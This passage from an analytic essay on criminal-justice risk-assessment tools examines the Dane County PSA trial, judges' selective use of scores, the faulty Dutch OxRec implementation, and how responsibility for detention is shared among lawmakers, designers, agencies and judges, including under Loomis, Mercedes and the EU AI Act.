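Despite the selective labels problem, the trial can compare how many people got cash bail needlessly with and without the scores. Suppose each group has 100 cases. We don't know how many people in each group would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, but the number should be about the same in both, because case numbers sorted people at random. If the court gives signature bonds to 50 of these people without the scores and to 55 with them, it has imposed needless cash bail on five fewer people when it had the scores, whatever the unknown number is.

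The actual differences were very small. In Imai and colleagues' counts, 211 of the 705 people with signature bonds committed a new offence when the court had not seen the PSA, compared with 202 of 705 when it had. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, found no significant change in mistaken releases, needless cash bail or the two combined. The results were similar for men and women and for white and non-white defendants.

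They also asked when showing the court a score would be worthwhile. Their best rule was to show it only when the scores for missed hearings and new offences were both fairly high and the person had the violence flag. Even that rule would have prevented only about one mistake in every 100 cases. Dolan has no flag, so under that rule the court would decide his case without seeing his scores.

#### The final results

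The analysis of 1,891 cases used interim data from a trial that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The PSA did change some decisions. Among people who scored 5 for new offences, 58 per cent got a signature bond when the court had no scores, compared with 45 per cent when it had them. Most of the others in this group got low cash bail.

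These changes brought no measurable benefit. New offences occurred in 27 per cent of cases without the PSA and 28 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Violence, missed hearings, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the PSA caused no harm, but more of the people who scored 5 had to find money for bail.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The PSA may have ranked people too poorly in Dane County, where the rate of missed hearings rose only modestly with the score. Or cash bail may have barely affected anyone's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of people would misbehave on one kind of bond but not on the other. If so, even a perfect score could have achieved very little, because the choice of bond made almost no difference.

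This second explanation also limits what we can learn from the trial about Dolan. A man jailed until his case is decided can't miss court, so a score that helped a judge choose the right people to jail might have effects that a choice about cash bail could not. The trial didn't test detention orders, but it does show that a court can receive scores, adjust its decisions towards them and get the same results as before.

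Dane County adopted the PSA before the final results of its randomized trial were in. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a county manager announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. Those results came four years later. By then the tool was a routine part of the hearing, which is what people fear when they say a score can become a substitute for reform.

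### When judges override a score

A judge who overrides a score may know something useful that the tool leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating facts or involved a violent charge against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, though having such an address did little to predict who would misbehave.

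Other overrides undo the consistency scores are supposed to provide. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss 2023) cites research from Kentucky in which judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, judges using a sentencing tool punished black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. But the tool would also have led to longer sentences for young people, which judges partly prevented by departing from it. A rule against overrides would therefore have prevented the unjust treatment of black defendants but led to unjustly long sentences for young people.

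Angelova and colleagues also found that judges were more likely to be harsher than the algorithm after a prominent local case, such as the arrest of a released defendant for a violent crime. Such a story does not change Dolan's risk. If the judge jails him because of the story, the score has not protected him from the pressure that scores were meant to reduce.

A tool's influence can also fade. Kentucky judges used risk assessments much more at first, then much less as official support waned. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a similar decline in Virginia. They find it somewhat reassuring because it suggests that judges are not handing their decisions over to machines. But if judges mostly do what they would have done anyway, the argument from consistency is much weaker, because it assumed that they would follow the scores.

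Some reviews are more favourable. Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies in 2019 and found that courts using risk tools had 37 per cent lower odds of locking people up, with slightly less reoffending. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A county that adopts a tool often makes other changes at the same time, such as hiring staff to supervise people on release, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of those changes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give more weight to the Dane County trial, and conclude that these tools have so far had "at most modest" effects on decisions before trial and at sentencing.

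### Judges who cite scores selectively

A risk score can matter even when it doesn't change the decision, because a judge can use it to explain that decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) draws on interviews with 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and 50 hours of observed hearings in one of them. The judges had little time and often little information. One said he used a score mainly when he was in a hurry and hadn't read the file, even though he thought a high score needed an explanation.

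In most of the hearings Esthappan watched, judges began by announcing that their decisions that day were "guided by a statistically validated risk assessment". When a score didn't support their decision, they said "despite" the score and gave their own view of the case. One judge dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old accused of having a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score came from an old criminal record. The same judge later detained a man with a low score because he was accused of carrying a gun with an extended magazine.

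A risk score adds little justification for detention if the judge cites it only when she agrees with it. Suppose she tells Dolan that she is jailing him partly because of his risk score of 4, but that morning she released a man with a 5 because she liked his answers. Both decisions may have been right, but Dolan's score doesn't explain why she treated the two men differently, and he has not heard the real reason for his detention. He would be better off if the judge said she didn't trust him, because his lawyer could at least respond to that.

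Esthappan concludes that judges used scores to legitimize punitive decisions. The interviews are better evidence that judges used scores selectively than that they used them punitively. One judge admitted using the score to justify releasing people whom a victim wanted in jail. The judge with the crack cocaine case set a score aside to be lenient. The study relies mostly on what judges said about themselves, and it didn't measure whether scores led to more detention. In Dane County, where researchers did measure this, the court was no harsher overall when it had the scores.

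There is still good reason to expect scores to push some judges towards detention. Judges already risk bad press for a mistaken release but not for a needless detention, and a high score lets a reporter ask why the judge ignored a warning. Judges told Esthappan that they feared this kind of publicity, and in two of the four counties they had to stand for re-election. A high score therefore makes release riskier for the judge, but a low score puts little pressure on her to release anyone. The Dane County figures for people who scored 5 are consistent with this, although more lenient decisions elsewhere offset them.

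### Pennsylvania's unused sentencing tool

Pennsylvania introduced a risk tool in July 2020 to help judges find people who might suit a sentence other than prison, but most judges didn't cite it. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges there. Only two said they consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had made a difference. One judge didn't believe the tool existed in the county and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview to check.

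A long public argument had made the tool almost useless. The legislature ordered it in 2010. Between 2017 and 2019, the state's sentencing commission received more than 100 public testimonies, overwhelmingly hostile, from civil liberties groups, academics and community organisations. Probation officers objected to the extra work. The commission responded by removing the most controversial features one at a time. In the final version, judges didn't see a score. If the person was at low or high risk, a small box on a form read "Additional Information", meaning the judge should consider ordering a background report. Judges already had settled habits for ordering these reports, and nearly half of those interviewed didn't find the reports helpful.

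The judges Pruss interviewed had agreed to talk about the tool, so they probably knew more about it than most of their colleagues. Pruss also discloses having campaigned against technology of this kind. But the commission's own analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentencing, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the interviews.

It is hard to say how far this applies to bail, because sentencing judges have more time and usually know more about the person. Pennsylvania's tool also gave judges much less information than the PSA does, and some of the judges who ignored it liked other risk tools. Pruss argues that risk tools should be abandoned because they use resources and have shown no benefit in practice. The Pennsylvania case is good evidence for abandoning that tool. For tools in general, the argument is about as strong as the evidence that their effects are small, and it would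 fail wherever a tool helped get people out of jail.

### Public acceptance

The testimony in Pennsylvania suggests that a statistical tool does not automatically make decisions more acceptable to the public. Critics called the tool racist and said it would repeat the system's biases. The commission responded to some of these objections, for example by having the tool predict new convictions instead of new arrests, but staff told Pruss there had been no public support from the start.

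People who testify at hearings have usually made up their minds, so they are not typical of the public. California's voters, a much larger group, rejected the 2018 law that would have made risk tools part of every county's bail system. But that law would also have abolished cash bail, so a voter could have opposed it to keep cash bail without objecting to risk scores.

To learn whether scores themselves change opinions, researchers would have to describe the same hearing to people chosen at random, vary only whether the judge used a score, and ask how fair the decision was. In a second version, the released man would commit a robbery, and people would say how much they blamed the judge. The judges Esthappan interviewed evidently expected a score to protect them. That expectation explains why they cite scores, but it isn't evidence that the public would forgive them.

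Such an experiment would also need to vary what participants know about the score. Someone might approve of jailing a "high-risk" man, then change their mind on learning how few people with that label are soon arrested for violence. If people approve only because they don't know that figure, they accept the score because its label misled them.

### What a score would have to do

A score can help make an order lawful only if a statute tells judges what they may use it for. Lawmakers could, for example, allow it as evidence of how often people miss court but forbid judges to treat it as proof that someone will flee or that milder measures would fail. They should also require staff to give Dolan's lawyer the points and the records behind them early enough to correct a mistake. The judge would still have to make her own findings about Dolan, and an appeal court could overturn an order that cited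 only his score.

Using a score to help justify the order to Dolan is harder. The printout would have to include the chance of error, so that the judge could see how often people with his score come to court. Faddoul and colleagues propose a tool that gives an error rate with each prediction and leaves the decision to the judge when the uncertainty is too high. Lawmakers would have to defend the threshold openly, and the prosecutor would need evidence about Dolan's own conduct. If these conditions are not met, the judge can use the score to decide what to ask Dolan, but not as a reason to jail him.

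The judge would also have to be honest about whether the score affected her decision. She could write down a provisional decision and her reasons before looking at the printout, then record what she changed and why. If she changed nothing, she should not tell Dolan that the score was one of her reasons. However, people tend to stick to what they have written, so this procedure might make a useful score even less influential. But it would show a court whether its tool affected decisions, and judging by the agreement rate in Dane County, it often would not.

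To deserve public acceptance, the system needs to publish its results. Each year, a county could report how many people with each score it jailed, how often judges were harsher or more lenient than the recommendation, and whether this varied by race. It could also report what the people it released went on to do. These figures would at least let voters judge the system on more than one notorious crime, though the county should say that they don't show what the people in jail would have done if released.

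A risk score needs the least justification when the court uses it only to release people. Under a rule like Kentucky's, people with low scores go home, and everyone else gets a hearing at which the score can't count against them. The state doesn't have to justify jailing anyone because of a statistic, and judges can't keep low-scoring people in jail by overriding the score. This doesn't resolve Jorgensen's worry that the people left waiting for a hearing will be poorer and easier to ignore. Courts could reduce that danger by holding those hearings quickly and giving everyone a lawyer.

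## Assigning responsibility among lawmakers, designers, agencies and judges

Suppose the judge orders Ray Dolan's detention partly because it was recommended under the court's release matrix, the local table that turns risk scores into recommendations. His lawyer asks who made that recommendation. The judge points to the office that printed it, and the office says it only applied the matrix. The tool's designers say their formula only estimates risk, and the officials who drew up the matrix say the judge was free to ignore it. All of them may be telling the truth, but nobody has taken responsibility for the recommendation.

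### The choices behind one order

The table follows the order back through the choices that led to it.

| Choice | Who makes it | How it affects Dolan | How he could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome to predict | Designers | A missed hearing counts the same whether he fled or mixed up the date | His lawyer can tell the judge what the score leaves out |
| The data | Designers, using court and police records | Defendants in other places determine how much his record counts | His lawyer can ask for a test on local cases |
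| The variables | Designers | His missed hearing counts, but his job does not | His lawyer can tell the judge about the job |
| The cut-points | Designers | Three points out of seven become a score of 4 | He has no practical way to |
| The release matrix | Local officials | The same scores can lead to a text message, supervision or jail | He can object to the recommendation, but rarely to the table |
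| The software and data entry | The agency that runs the tool | A mistake can change his score without anyone noticing | His lawyer can recalculate the score from the records |
| The staff training | The agency | It affects how much people trust the score | He will probably never see it |
| The detention order | The judge | He goes to jail | He can argue at the hearing and appeal |

Dolan can argue directly only about his own record and the order itself. Other people decided everything else before his arrest, and none of them has to appear in court.

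The matrix matters most because it turns a risk estimate into a recommendation about the defendant's liberty. Moore and colleagues report that, for people in the highest category, the matrix in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, recommends that the judge hold a hearing on whether the constitution permits detention and, if detention is not permitted, release them under the strictest conditions. Officials elsewhere could recommend detention for the same category. A defendant with identical scores would then face a different recommendation, even though the PSA itself had not changed.

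The PSA's sponsors now say, correctly, that their formula doesn't recommend detention. But according to Moore and colleagues, the sponsors first presented it as a tool for recommending detention as well as release conditions, and many courts still read the highest scores as a recommendation to detain. The sponsors know this, so they share responsibility for it. They already forbid courts to calculate scores by hand, and they could also forbid any matrix that recommends detention and check whether courts comply.

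### Four theories of responsibility

People who ask who is responsible for Dolan's detention may want to know who is to blame, or who has a duty to explain the decision to him and put it right if it was wrong. These can be different people, since a new minister may have to answer for a mistake she had no part in.

#### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn while in use can create a responsibility gap. We normally blame people for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. If the machine changes its own rules after its makers sell it, perhaps nobody meets that condition.

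This may be true of some machines, but the PSA is a fixed formula, so anyone who has it can work out in advance which score any set of facts will produce. If the formula misleads a judge, somebody could have discovered the problem beforehand. There is therefore no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, though it may well have been nobody's job to check.

#### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. He thought that officials should still answer personally for what they contributed, unless they had a good excuse, such as ignorance that was not their fault.

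This seems right for most of the table. Neither the official who wrote "detain" in the matrix nor the judge who signed the order can escape blame by pointing to the other's part in the decision. One person's fault doesn't reduce another's, just as a guard who leaves a door unlocked is no less to blame because a second guard did the same.

Some failures are harder to trace to anyone. The designers might assume that courts will use the scores only to set conditions of release, while local officials assume that the designers have tested the scores for use in detention decisions. Both assumptions could be reasonable, but together they produce a rule for detaining people that nobody has tested. To prevent this, someone must be in charge of the whole process, from the tool's design to its use in court.

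#### Blame for the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, worries that blame will fall on the wrong person. In a 2019 article, she described human operators as "moral crumple zones" because they often take the blame for an automated system's failure although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

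The description fits a clerk who enters Dolan's record into faulty software. It fits the judge less well, because she can reject the recommendation and must give reasons for her decision. Judges can also use a score to deflect blame, as some do by citing it only when it supports their decision. But if a hidden error produced the score, blaming only the judge would protect the people who should have found the error.

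#### The state as the only jailer

Another view is that the state can't hand over the duty to justify detaining Dolan, because only the state may lock him up, however accurate a company's software is. The state may buy a formula, but it must still be able to explain to Dolan why he is in jail. The legal philosopher Alon Harel makes a related argument against private punishment. He thinks it subjects the prisoner to the judgment of a private party instead of the public's.

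This is the best answer from Dolan's point of view, because he should not have to find out whether a programmer or a county committee made the mistake before anyone will correct it. But the state can't use it to work out which official failed or how to prevent the next failure, so Thompson's view is needed as well. The state should answer to Dolan for the whole decision and hold each official responsible for their part in it.

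### The Dutch OxRec case

In the Netherlands, a risk tool called OxRec gave wrong results for years without anyone in charge noticing, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid). OxRec estimates the chance that a person will reoffend within one or two years. The three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, when they advised prosecutors and courts about both suspects and convicted people. It therefore covered people in Dolan's position, though it was not purely a tool for detention before trial.

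OxRec, a risk tool that researchers at Oxford published in 2016, uses thirteen facts, including age, past violence, drug misuse, income and a score for the person's neighbourhood. It classes the risk of any new offence within two years as "medium" from 30 per cent and "high" from 50 per cent.

#### Three software faults

The probation service built the formula into its own software in 2018. The inspectorate read the code and found three faults that had been there from the start:

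1. The software swapped the formulas for people who had been in detention and people who had not. This made the risk look too low for the first group and too high for the second.
2. It treated anyone detained for less than six months as if they had not been detained. Because of the swap, this accidentally gave them the right formula.
3. It gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 in the estimate for any new offence, so the risk for people who misused drugs came out too low.

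The service had also left out two facts that the original formula used. It dropped migration background because counting it would have discriminated by ethnicity. The formula instead gave everyone 30.75 per cent of the weight for a migration background, the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners whose records the Oxford researchers had used. The service had no data on severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so everyone was scored as having none. The inspectorate accepts that there can be good reasons to leave a fact out, but the service should then have had all the other weights recalculated.

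Those weights came from 37,100 Swedish prisoners held at some point between 2001 and 2009. The service applied them to Dutch suspects, many of whom had never been in prison, and used different definitions for eleven of the thirteen facts. In the Swedish data, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch staff also counted volunteering and looking after children. Before adopting OxRec, the service asked the tool's developers to test it on Dutch records. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and the estimates were much too high. The developers lowered everyone's estimate by the same factor but kept the Swedish weights.

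#### What the 21 per cent measures

To find out how much these problems mattered, the inspectorate calculated the result for each of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. It then compared the service's version with the formula its developers intended.

| Prediction | Right category | Category too low | Category too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new offence | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
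| New violent offence | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The risk category for any new offence was therefore wrong for about 21 per cent of the combinations, usually because it was too low. The press release from the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), instead says that the risk was wrong in approximately a quarter of recommendations. It doesn't explain the figure, which is probably 21 per cent rounded up too far.

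The simulation counted each combination of answers once, although some describe thousands of people and others may describe nobody. Neither number is therefore a share of real recommendations, and the real share of wrong categories could be higher or lower. The 21 per cent also includes the effect of the two missing facts, so repairing the three faults would not have removed all of it.

The errors may also not have been mostly underestimates for the people the service actually advised on. OxRec offers four answers for length of detention, and three of them are for six months or more. A list of all combinations gives each answer equal weight, so about three quarters of it describes people with long detentions, for whom the swap made the risk look too low. This may explain why the estimate was too low for 75 per cent of the combinations. Long detentions are presumably much rarer among real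 suspects. For a suspect who had never been detained, the swap would have raised the estimate, so Dolan might have looked more dangerous than the formula's developers intended.

#### What staff learned about the tool

The probation service's policy was that OxRec supported officers' judgment and did not replace it. But an internal training podcast told officers that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. It urged them to use both their judgment and OxRec. It suggested that an officer who judged a risk to be medium when OxRec rated it low could check whether OxRec's percentage was within a point or two of medium, and adjust their judgment accordingly. The inspectorate saw this as encouraging officers to adopt OxRec's result when they disagreed with it.

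The software entered OxRec's result into the report automatically and then immediately prompted the officer for a conclusion. An officer who disagreed with the result had to explain why. The software didn't show which facts had raised the estimate, so officers had little chance of noticing errors. Some of the five officers the inspectorate interviewed said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and meant they had to think less. Others said they still had to justify their conclusion in full.

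Officers' conclusions matched OxRec's in 78 per cent of cases. This doesn't prove that officers copied the result, because people often agree with a tool they have not seen, as the trial in Dane County showed. Better evidence comes from a study by the Free University in Amsterdam, which found that OxRec and the person's criminal record had the most influence on officers' conclusions about reoffending in general, though OxRec was not decisive.

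#### Warnings and delay

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because migrants are concentrated in certain areas. When a member of parliament asked about this, Dekker (2020), the minister responsible, answered that the score reflected a suspect's social and economic position, not ethnicity. That answer misses van Dijck's point that the two often go together. The probation service replied that the score changed the estimate by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid countered that a score with so little effect probably doesn't improve the prediction enough to justify the risk of discrimination.

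No person or body was in charge of the algorithms. Knowledge about them was scattered across the three organisations, and nobody regularly tested whether they still worked. The formula was public, so a defence lawyer or researcher could in principle have recalculated a score and found the fault. The fault still went uncorrected for about seven years, which shows that publishing a formula is not much use if nobody is responsible for checking it.

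The inspectorate warned the service's directors in July 2025. According to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the service repaired the swapped formulas that autumn and suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the ministry sent the inspectorate's report to parliament. When asked why the suspension had not come sooner, van Bruggen said the service needed time to prepare new working methods (*Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). During the suspension, officers were to rely on their own structured assessments and have colleagues check them. The plan was to bring OxRec back once the service had made all the improvements.

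#### The unknown effect on courts

According to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), the service's director, Jessica Westerik, could not rule out that people had gone free too early or served longer sentences because of wrong OxRec scores, but she thought this very unlikely. Nobody has studied whether the wrong scores changed any court's decision. The inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mentioned OxRec, but courts publish only some of their judgments, and a mention doesn't show that the score mattered.

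The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid says OxRec's effect on the recommendations can't be reconstructed, because a human judgment lay behind every one. The service had pointed to that same human judgment to reassure people that OxRec was not making the decisions.

The inspectorate says the service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018. If the service kept each person's answers, it could also recalculate the scores, count how many people OxRec had placed in the wrong category, and see how often the officer had chosen the same wrong category. It could then tell those people, beginning with anyone still in custody. They could ask a court to reconsider their cases, although the new scores would not prove what an officer would have written with a correct score.

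### Legal answers

#### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known American ruling on risk scores concerns sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The risk tool COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the tool's maker kept the formula secret.

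The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers that went into the score, and that the judge had given other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required warnings in reports that contain the scores, for instance that the formula is secret and that nobody had validated COMPAS for Wisconsin. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

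Under *Loomis*, nearly all the responsibility falls on the sentencing judge, who must treat the score cautiously even though the company need not show her how it is calculated. But she cannot tell from a general warning that the tool may be unreliable whether a particular score is wrong. Checking the answers entered into the tool may not help either. With OxRec, an officer could have entered every fact about a suspect correctly and still got the wrong percentage. Finding the fault required testing the software against the formula, which a defendant cannot do if the formula is secret.

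#### *State v. Mercedes*

*State v. Mercedes* (2018) is closer to Dolan's case, because it concerns detention before trial. New Jersey's release matrix could recommend against release because of the charge, whatever the person's scores. The state's supreme court held that such a recommendation can't justify detention by itself, unless the charge is one of the few, such as murder, for which the legislature created a presumption of detention.

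This ruling puts responsibility in the right places. If lawmakers want a charge to count against release, they must say so in a statute, and officials can't create that rule by filling in a box in a table. The judge must find reasons in the evidence about the person in front of her. If a New Jersey judge jailed Dolan only because of how the matrix treated his robbery charge, he would have good grounds for appeal. The ruling would help him much less if the judge cited the matrix along with several weak reasons of her own. It also doesn't require anyone to test the software.

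#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also gives duties to those who provide and use the tool. Broadly, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and make it accurate enough. The organisation that uses it must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. An organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. This could apply to an agency that removes variables and writes its own software, as the Dutch service did. People can also ask for an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them.

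Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a criminal activity. Systems that assess the risk of offending but fall outside the ban count as high-risk. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as this one to December 2027 at the latest.

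Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid thinks OxRec looks at first like a banned system, since it predicts crime by profiling people. The inspectorate concludes that the ban doesn't apply, because an officer considers other facts and makes the final assessment. On this view, an officer who simply copied the score would remove the reason the tool is lawful, so the coin-toss lesson is a legal problem as well as a bad way to train people.

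According to the inspectorate in January 2026, OxRec would have until 2 August 2030 to meet most of the requirements, because it is a high-risk system that a public authority already uses. That would be twelve years after the service adopted it. A significant change to the design can make the requirements apply sooner, and retraining OxRec might count as one. The duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they use is already in force.

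#### Whether OxRec is AI at all

The probation service argued that the AI Act didn't cover OxRec because the tool doesn't keep learning while in use. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, agree with the inspectorate that this doesn't exempt the tool. Under Article 3, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, and most machine-learning systems now in use don't adapt.

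The harder issue is whether OxRec infers how to produce its results, as the Act's definition requires. Its developers used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s for estimating how long patients will survive. The inspectorate calls this machine learning because the computer worked out the weights from records of prisoners who had or had not reoffended. People chose the variables and how to combine them, but Bijlsma and colleagues point out that the same is true of some simple spam filters, which everyone calls machine learning.

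They think both readings of the definition have serious drawbacks. A broad reading could bring much of the ordinary statistics used in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act, while a narrow one would leave out formulas that can lead to people losing their liberty, a danger the Act expressly mentions. The Commission's guidelines favour the broad reading but aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

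Bijlsma and colleagues are also unconvinced by the inspectorate's distinction between OxRec and three tools for sexual offences. The inspectorate says those three are not AI because people devised their scoring rules, although the rules also came from statistical research. Some such tools can be completed on paper, in which case they are not "machine-based" and fall outside the definition of AI. Detention affects a person in the same way whether an official calculated the score by computer or by hand. A country that wants to protect detainees should therefore require testing and explanation for every formula that can affect detention, whether or not it counts as AI.

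### Whether "the judge decides" is enough

Officials often answer concerns about risk tools by saying that a human makes the decision. Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, says there is "always meaningful human intervention" when the service uses OxRec. The entry dates from four days after the suspension, and the intervention had not revealed the swapped formulas in about seven years.

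It is partly right to hold the judge responsible. She is the only person involved who hears Dolan and the only one with the authority to jail him. She can release him whatever his risk score, and a higher court can review her reasons. If she chooses to rely on a score she doesn't understand, she is responsible for that choice. If lawmakers took the decision away from her, Dolan would lose his best chance to be heard.

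But the judge can correct only the mistakes she can see. Dolan's lawyer can show her the record if the clerk enters a fact wrongly, but if the software uses the wrong formula, the printout still looks normal. To correct a score, she also needs time to question it, some knowledge of how often it is wrong, and as much freedom to reject it as to follow it. A rule like the Dutch one, which makes people explain themselves only when they disagree, pushes them towards agreement.

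Courts already expect the people who supply other kinds of evidence to answer for its reliability. A judge decides whether to convict a driver, but the breathalyser must still be tested. If a laboratory confuses two blood samples, it must answer for the mistake, even if the judge did nothing wrong. People who build and run risk tools should have the same duty. The judge remains responsible for deciding whether a reliable score or blood test justifies her order.

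The judge has the authority to jail Dolan, but that is a poor reason to hold the judge responsible for missing the fault in the software.

### What each actor should be able to show

Dolan's lawyer should be able to ask for the following. If the people responsible for a risk score can't supply their part, the court should give that score no weight against Dolan.

- **Lawmakers** should be able to show which purposes of detention a score may serve, how much risk the law requires, and which public body is in charge of the tool from its design to its use in court.
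- **Designers** should be able to show what the tool predicts, whose records they used, why they chose each variable and cut-point, and how often people with each score do what it predicts. They should also state which uses they forbid and what they do when a court ignores them.
- **Officials who write the release matrix** should be able to show who approved each recommendation, what evidence supports it, and which statute allows any box that recommends detention.
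- **The agency that runs the tool** should be able to show that its software gives the same results as the published formula, that someone has tested it on recent local cases, and that its training describes the tool's errors as frankly as those of its staff. It should keep the data needed to recalculate old scores.
- **The prosecutor** should be able to show evidence about Dolan himself that supports detention without the score.
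- **The judge** should be able to show what she relied on, why a milder measure would fail, and whether she would have made the same order without the score.
- **The state as a whole** should be able to show Dolan one office that must answer him. If a fault comes to light, that office should find the people it affected, tell them, and arrange a prompt new hearing for anyone still in jail.
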